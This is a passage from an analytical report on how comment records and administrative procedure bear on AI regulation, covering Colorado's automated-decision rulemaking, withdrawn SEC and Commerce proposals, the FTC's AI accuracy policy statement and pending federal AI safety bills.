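Commenters can also challenge an agency's authority outside court. The attorney general must give an opinion on the legality of every agency's rules before they are issued, including, in this case, his own. The legislature's lawyers also review new rules, and rules lapse after a set period unless legislators vote to extend them. A letter arguing that a provision goes beyond the Act can therefore be used again in the legislature's review.

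### What the Chamber's requests are worth

Crenshaw's October letter asks the Department to change the text and to put certain things on the record. The requests about the record vary a good deal in how useful they would be in a lawsuit.

The Chamber complained that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses, and asked for one. The August statement contains no figures. California's agency, by contrast, had to publish an economic assessment, and challengers can dispute its numbers.

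Colorado lets the public request two kinds of analysis of a proposed rule, both with early deadlines. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposal's publication in the Colorado Register, the state's official journal. The Attorney General's department filed its proposal on 11 August and the Register appears twice a month, so that window probably closed at the end of August. The state's Department of Regulatory Agencies then decides whether to require the analysis. If it does, the agency may not adopt the rule without completing the analysis. Anyone can also require an agency to produce a "regulatory analysis", which includes the rule's probable costs, by asking at least 15 days before the hearing, in this case by 11 October.

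The Chamber requested the analysis in its letter for the 26 October hearing, which was too late for either procedure. Unless someone used one of them in time, the Department broke no rule by omitting the analysis. The Chamber could still cite its request as evidence that the Department knew cost was in dispute and had no cost evidence to weigh. That argument is strongest on human review, because the Act limits that right to what is commercially reasonable. The Department could reply that its rule lets each company prove its own costs, and a judge would probably accept that. Cost figures from the Chamber's members would help more in court than a request for the Department's figures, because they would give the Department something specific to answer or ignore.

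The Chamber wanted the duties under the rules to begin twelve months after publication, or in stages. If the Department believed it had no power to grant such a delay, the Chamber asked it to "say so on the record". On timing, the Department's cover letter to the interim draft had said only that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

Each possible response gives the Chamber something to use. If the Department says it has no power to delay, a judge will review that legal reason without deference. If the reason is wrong, the refusal has no other basis, as was the case with the ending of DACA. If the Department says it could delay but won't, it must explain why. If it ignores the request, the Chamber can argue that it overlooked an important objection.

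The Chamber argues that several provisions add duties the Act doesn't contain. If the Department wrote that it can only clarify the Act and not change it, the Chamber could also quote that admission against all of those provisions.

The request is a weak way to get more time, though, because the legislature chose 1 January 2027 and a department's rule cannot postpone a statute. If the Department delayed its rules, companies would still owe the Act's duties, but without the examples and safe answers that the rules supply. The Chamber has better reason to distrust the promise of leniency, which doesn't bind anyone. Weiser has served the two consecutive terms the state constitution allows and leaves office in January, so his successor will do almost all the enforcing.

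In its two main arguments about the text, the Chamber claims that the Department exceeded its authority, so a judge would decide them afresh. The argument against the presumption of influence will probably fail. The Chamber is right that the Act requires an output to affect the outcome, but the Act expressly lets the Department clarify that requirement with "presumptions". The law also commonly places the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, and a rejected applicant cannot know what the manager read.

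The Chamber also objects to the interim draft's requirement that companies name their sources of personal data, including data brokers and courts. The Act calls for the "types, categories, and sources" of the data, and the Chamber argues that listing categories would be pointless if companies had to name every source. This is unconvincing because a tenant who learns that a landlord used "criminal history" still doesn't know which database to correct. The complaint that a company cannot trace its broker's own suppliers within 15 days is much stronger, because it is a practical problem that the Chamber's members could document.

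A successful challenge might not invalidate all of the rules, because Rule 1.2 of the August draft would keep the remaining provisions in force if a court found one invalid. The judge who blocked HUD's 2020 rule blocked all of it despite a similar clause, but that was a hurried preliminary ruling.

### What EPIC's letters preserve

EPIC and its allies also wrote in July and again on the day of the hearing, when EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified. According to EPIC's report two days later, she warned that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

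If a business group sues, this material helps the Department by supporting the finding that the rules are needed and by showing a court that the Department chose between competing demands instead of simply siding against industry. The Department's own papers would help much less, since they mainly describe each rule's purpose.

Consumer groups could also bring their own claim, and their best one would challenge the choice of Standard 2. The Act covers any factor that is more than de minimis (usually meaning too small to matter), but Standard 2 treats everything short of a substantial factor as de minimis. In the hiring example, a score that decided who got the job could fall outside a law about tools that affect outcomes. This argument requires no study or cost estimate. The notice also helps consumer groups because the Department presented the narrower reading of de minimis as one of two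 based on the Act's wording and Colorado case law, so it would struggle to argue to a judge that this reading was untenable.

The Department would answer that the legislature gave it discretion to clarify the phrase, and that its presumption still catches most scoring tools. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, told clients in August to expect tools that rank or score people to be covered whichever standard the Department chose (*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, 2026). The Department's answer is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company can use Standard 2 to rebut the presumption. A group would also have to show that the rule harms it or its members, which is harder for an advocacy group than for a regulated company.

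The July submission asks the department to close loopholes in the Act's text, and that wording could be used against EPIC. It comes close to asking the department to amend the Act, which the department may not do. If a judge doubted that a strict provision had any basis in the Act, the Chamber's lawyers could quote the request as a sign that the provision's supporters had the same doubt. EPIC would have been safer arguing that the Act, properly read, has no such loophole.

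The comments may matter most if Weiser's successor weakens the rules. The new attorney general would have to repeat notice and comment, and opponents could point to the warnings already on file and ask why the Department no longer believed them. People who lose a job or a home have few other ways to object, because the Act gives them no new right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A company accused of a violation also has 60 days to fix it, according to Staney.

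### xAI's suit over the earlier law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 act, which was then still on the books, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The legislature replaced that act the following month, but the case goes on. Staney reports that a court order keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, so the attorney general may be unable to penalise anyone when the duties begin in January.

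The comment letters have little bearing on xAI's case. A suit against a state statute, rather than against rules, normally rests on the Constitution or conflicting federal law, and comments a department received later can't create or fix that kind of defect. The replacement of the act matters more, because xAI has to show that the new law harms it in the way the old one did, even though the new one consists largely of notices, explanations and reviews. If it cannot, the judge may dismiss the case as moot, which would presumably end the hold without deciding whether the new law is valid.

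The rules could still affect the case, because a court deciding whether a statute is too vague to obey can consider how the enforcing agency interprets it, and the Department has now supplied definitions and worked examples. If the judge nevertheless struck down the ADMT Act, its rules would also be invalid, however strong the record behind them.

Among its sources of authority, the Department also cites a rulemaking power "as enacted by SB24-205", the bill that created the 2024 act. This hardly matters for the ADMT rules, since the 2026 Act supplies three other powers. The chatbot rules rely more on general grants of power, because the chatbot act does not itself order any rulemaking. Their other support, which is probably enough, is the attorney general's power to make rules under the state's consumer protection law and the 2026 Act's power over the part of the code that now contains the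 chatbot act.

The hold on enforcement may mislead companies that dislike the rules but would rather let xAI pay for the litigation. An order about enforcement does not obviously extend the 35-day deadline for challenging a rule in state court. A company that waits for the xAI ruling could learn in the spring that the Act has survived, after its own time to challenge the rules ran out in February.

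## Federal AI measures that were withdrawn or skipped the procedure

California and Colorado have finished their rulemakings on automated decisions. Federal agencies have seldom finished a binding rule on AI, so federal judges have had few records to review. The judge who blocked HUD's 2020 fair-housing rule came closest to reviewing one, but he ruled without discussing the comments. No court has reviewed the records of four later measures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew a proposal. The Commerce Department seems to have abandoned another, and it issued a rule on AI chips under a law that exempts such rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement, which is not supposed to be binding.

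### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics, including AI, in their dealings with investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the aim as stopping firms from using these tools to influence investors in ways that benefit the firms and harm the investors. For example, a trading app that earns money on every trade could detect that one customer trades more after an evening alert about falling prices, then send her one every evening even though she loses money on most of the trades.

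The firm would have had to check whether its software took the firm's own interests into account and whether that put those interests ahead of the customer's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect. Telling the customer about the conflict would not have been enough.

The main objections concerned breadth and cost. The SEC's definition covered any analytical or computational method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and one of its examples was a spreadsheet that uses past market returns to recommend a mix of assets. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" and pressed the SEC to withdraw or substantially revise the proposal, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Industry groups also argued that existing rules let firms deal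 with many conflicts by disclosing them.

The SEC would have needed good answers to the comments on its proposal. In October 2023, while the proposal was pending, the Fifth Circuit held that the SEC had acted arbitrarily in a rule on companies buying back their own shares. The SEC had not properly addressed commenters' suggestions for measuring that rule's economic effects. The court later vacated the rule.

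On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew the analytics proposal and thirteen others in a single notice. Nine days earlier, its new chairman, Paul Atkins, had told Congress that the SEC was returning rulemaking to "regular order", according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers*. In the notice, *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), the Commission wrote that it did not intend to finalise any of the fourteen and would issue a new proposal if it returned to their subjects.

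Supporters could have sued over the withdrawal, but their prospects were poor because courts defer heavily to such decisions. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit did send back a mine-safety agency's withdrawal of a proposed air-quality standard because the agency had not explained it adequately. A similar win would probably have brought only a longer explanation.

### What the withdrawn docket is worth

A later commission that wanted to adopt the 2023 text would have to issue a new proposal and take comments again (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). The old letters belong to a proceeding that has ended, so they would enter the new record only if the SEC considered them for the new rule or someone filed them again. An association that assumed its 2023 letter still counted might discover in court that nobody had raised its point in the new record.

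Refiling an old letter takes a few minutes, but the evidence in it goes out of date. For example, a 2023 survey of brokers' software would be poor evidence about agents that can now research and place trades by themselves.

The old comments are more useful as advance warning. A later commission knows the spreadsheet example will provoke objections, so it can write a narrower definition. It can also ask firms for cost figures in the new proposal, much as the FCC asked for evidence in *Prometheus*. Unlike the road-safety agency in the airbag case, it would have little to retract, because the SEC's 2025 notice contains no finding that conflicts of interest in software are harmless.

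The legal authority is a bigger problem. In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit vacated the SEC's rules on private fund advisers, partly because it concluded that one of the powers the SEC had used covered only retail customers. The SEC had relied on the same power for the analytics proposal, which would also have protected investors in private funds. Better evidence would not fix this problem, so a new proposal limited to retail customers would be much safer.

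### Reports on very large models

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a proposal that would have required developers of the largest models to report to the bureau every quarter.

According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the duty would have applied to two things:

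- an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations; and
- a computing cluster networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster and capable of at least 10^20 operations per second.

Each report would have covered the company's plans for the next six months, and BIS would then have sent questions. WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024) lists the subjects as development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous capabilities.

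A cluster that barely met the reporting threshold would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full speed to perform the 10^26 operations that make a training run reportable. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, it would need about five weeks. A company could therefore plan, start and finish a reportable training run between two quarterly reports, which is presumably why BIS wanted to know about plans.

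CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, supported the effort to keep these models safe but asked BIS to allow reports once or twice a year. That request was specific enough for an agency to accept, adjust or reject in a paragraph. If each report looked six months ahead, two a year would still have covered the whole year, but one would have missed any run that a company planned for the other six months. BIS could have accepted annual reports by asking for twelve months of plans, though companies' forecasts would be less reliable that far ahead.

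The Defense Production Act, on which BIS relied, exempts regulations from section 553 but requires the agency to publish them and allow at least 30 days for comment. BIS therefore could not have skipped public comment entirely, as it can with export controls.

The other main basis was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. The revocation did not cancel the proposal, so in theory a later administration could pick it up where it stopped, though that would be unwise. Developers have trained far more models above 10^26 operations since 2024, so the original estimates of cost and of how many companies would report must be out of date. A company that had no reason to comment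 in 2024 could fairly complain if BIS finalised the rule without seeking comment again.

### The chip rule and the export-control exemption

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would require companies to get a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. It also changed a programme for approved data centres and put new controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models.

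BIS issued this as an interim final rule, so it took effect before anyone could comment. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives 15 May as the deadline for both comments and compliance, so BIS could not have revised the rule in response to the last comments before companies had to comply.

Most agencies would risk a lawsuit with that timetable and would need a reason, such as good cause, to skip the proposal. BIS needed no reason because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its export controls from the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions.

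The exemption frees BIS from having to hold a comment period, publish a proposal, disclose the studies behind it, consider comment letters or explain the final rule in a preamble, although BIS often does some of this voluntarily. It also removes the review provisions, so a company can't ask a judge to apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to the administrative record, which leaves little use for the record.

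Suppose a chip maker had sent BIS sales data showing that buyers who were denied a licence would switch to Chinese suppliers within a year. Under section 553 this would be a significant comment, and a rule that ignored it would probably not survive a court challenge. But the export law lets BIS ignore the data without legal consequence, so the chip maker could only try to persuade BIS, the White House or Congress.

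A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or that BIS has plainly exceeded its powers, though the second argument rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (D.C. Cir. 2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a list that restricts exports to named businesses. Commerce had listed it over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the statute did not allow listing on human-rights grounds. Because the APA did not apply, the company had to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory limit on its power, and the court found that it was unlikely to do so. Evidence that Commerce had the facts wrong would not have met that standard.

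If BIS proposed a chip control and then took comments for four months, foreign buyers could stock up in the meantime, and the public record might reveal what intelligence agencies know about smuggling. These are strong reasons to exempt a rule that adds a smuggler to a list, but weaker reasons to exempt a worldwide licensing system that BIS gave companies four months to prepare for. BIS could have asked for evidence on the system's general design without announcing which countries would face the tightest limits.

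The exemption also made the rule easy to abandon, because BIS could skip the comments that the APA ordinarily requires before a repeal. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. People who thought national security required the chip limits had no more chance to contest their removal than chip makers had to contest their adoption.

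### The FTC's policy statement on state AI laws

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI systems whose makers steer their answers. It is based on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC assumes that people use AI to get accurate answers, and reasons that a company may deceive them if it distorts the output towards an undisclosed objective, including an ideological one (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026)). Ordinary errors would not count as deception, but overstating how rarely a system makes mistakes could, according to a client note by the law firm Spencer Fane (2026).

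The theory extends to companies that adjust their systems to obey state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides such laws where the two conflict. It gave Colorado's AI act as an example, although Colorado had replaced that act almost seven weeks earlier.

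Suppose a state law leads a lender to adjust a credit model that wrongly rejects too many applicants from one group. If the deception lies in hiding the adjustment, the lender can disclose it and obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception. The FTC then has a good argument for requiring disclosure but a poor one for overriding the state law.

The two best-known critical comments came from groups that had also opposed HUD's algorithm defences or commented in Colorado. EFF (2026) argued that the statement violates the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its disclaimers make the problem worse. It also argued that the FTC lacks the power to displace state laws, and that the vague wording would let officials informally pressure AI companies. EPIC (2026) also denied that the FTC has that power and wrote that the agency had failed to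 show how obeying a state law deceives anyone.

A judge would decide the constitutional and statutory questions afresh, so critics can raise them later whether or not the FTC answers them now. EPIC's point about the missing explanation, however, depends on the record. If the FTC adopts the statement without addressing that point and a court agrees to review the statement, the omission could be a reason to set it aside.

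### When a court will review a policy statement

A binding rule on this subject would have taken a long time. To define a deceptive practice by rule, the FTC has to follow section 18 of the FTC Act, which requires more than section 553. It must publish an advance notice, show that the practice is prevalent, hold an informal hearing at which participants can sometimes cross-examine witnesses, and support the rule with substantial evidence. Section 18 also lets the FTC issue policy statements without these steps.

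In exchange, the FTC's statement lacks the force of law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC framed it as guidance. If the FTC later sues a company, it must prove that the company deceived people, not just that it departed from the guidance.

Nobody can challenge the July text in court, because the FTC may still change or drop it. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a court could review a final version only if the FTC had completed its decision-making and the result determined rights or duties or had legal consequences. A vote by the commissioners would meet the first condition. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit refused to review an FTC letter on telemarketing software because staff had written it and the commissioners might have disagreed.

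The dispute would therefore be about legal consequences. If the FTC announced how it expected to use its powers but remained free to decide each case differently, a court would normally make a company wait until the FTC sued it before hearing a challenge. But courts sometimes review guidance that works like a rule in practice, for instance because staff must follow it or because companies that comply are safe from enforcement.

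*Texas v. EEOC* (5th Cir. 2019) is the closest precedent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had issued guidance on employers' use of criminal records, which warned that following a state law would not necessarily excuse an employer. Texas, which bars people with certain convictions from some state jobs, sued and won because the court found that the guidance bound the Commission's staff and gave employers a safe harbour. The court prohibited the Commission from treating the guidance as binding.

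A state with an AI law could make a similar argument against the FTC, but Texas had an advantage because the guidance threatened it as an employer. A state that only regulates AI companies would have to show that the FTC's statement damaged its ability to enforce its own law, and a court outside the Fifth Circuit might be less receptive. The state's case would be much stronger if the final statement told FTC staff to treat compliance with a named state law as deceptive than if it said that such compliance "may" be deceptive in some circumstances.

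A company or the Justice Department might also cite the statement in a lawsuit over a state law. Judges need not accept an agency's opinion that federal law overrides state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to such an opinion from the Food and Drug Administration, partly because the agency had put it in the preamble to a final rule without letting states comment. The FTC avoids that criticism by taking comments now, and this may be the main legal benefit of its docket.

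The statement could still change what companies do without any court reviewing it. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who commented on it, told News From The States that its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". A cautious company might drop a safeguard a state wanted, and nobody would have a final decision to challenge.

### What the bills before Congress would require

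Congress could give an AI regulator its own rulemaking procedure. If a statute lets an agency make rules but sets no special procedure, section 553 and the arbitrary-and-capricious test apply by default. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were under consideration in early December 2026. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

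Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with testing done by independent organisations. Decisions on individual models would resemble the decision on a bank application in *Camp v. Pitts* more than a general rule, and a developer whose model was refused would ask a judge to review the file on that model. Outsiders could comment on the general rules about testing and approval, but they would have little part in making that file unless the Act gave them one. Hashim and colleagues regard the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does. That would help a developer that wanted to sue, since an informal refusal may leave no file or reasons for a judge to examine.

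The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would need by far the most rulemaking. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Colorado needed pages of rules and examples to explain the similar phrase "meaningful human review".

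According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. They call that a very long wait given the pace of AI, but it is fairly short for writing rules. Colorado took six months to adopt rules after its act was signed, and California took ten months from formal proposal to final approval. A federal regulator would also have to hire staff, and developers would hold most of the evidence it needed.

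The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and are still asking experts for suggestions on the text. A rule on confidential test results would be useful, because without one the regulator would have to reconcile confidentiality with its duty to disclose the technical data behind a proposal.

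Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised, set out a procedure for emergency orders. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer subject to an order could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal trial court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit, and no other court could review the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

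The challenger usually carries the burden of proof, but here the Secretary would. The hearing would also produce evidence after the decision, which the Supreme Court refused to allow in *Camp*. That makes sense for an emergency order, because the Secretary might have had only hours to collect evidence. But the developer would know far more about its model than the Secretary, and much would therefore depend on whether the hearing officer could make it hand over documents.

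The July version also gave the regulator 180 days from enactment to set up a confidential channel for reporting serious safety incidents, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), and exempted assessment reports from freedom of information requests. If the channel needed a binding rule, 180 days would leave little time to propose it, take comments and respond to them. An agency this short of time is tempted to issue an interim final rule and claim good cause for skipping prior comment, but courts generally don't accept a statutory deadline alone as good cause. Congress can avoid the problem by expressly permitting an interim rule and setting a date for the final one.

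Too few staff may be a bigger problem than too little time. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, argues that the July text did little to establish the office that would carry it out. An office with few engineers would struggle to answer a 200-page technical comment from a large developer, however much time it had.

The bills will expire unless Congress passes them before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could settle the procedure before any regulator has to use it.
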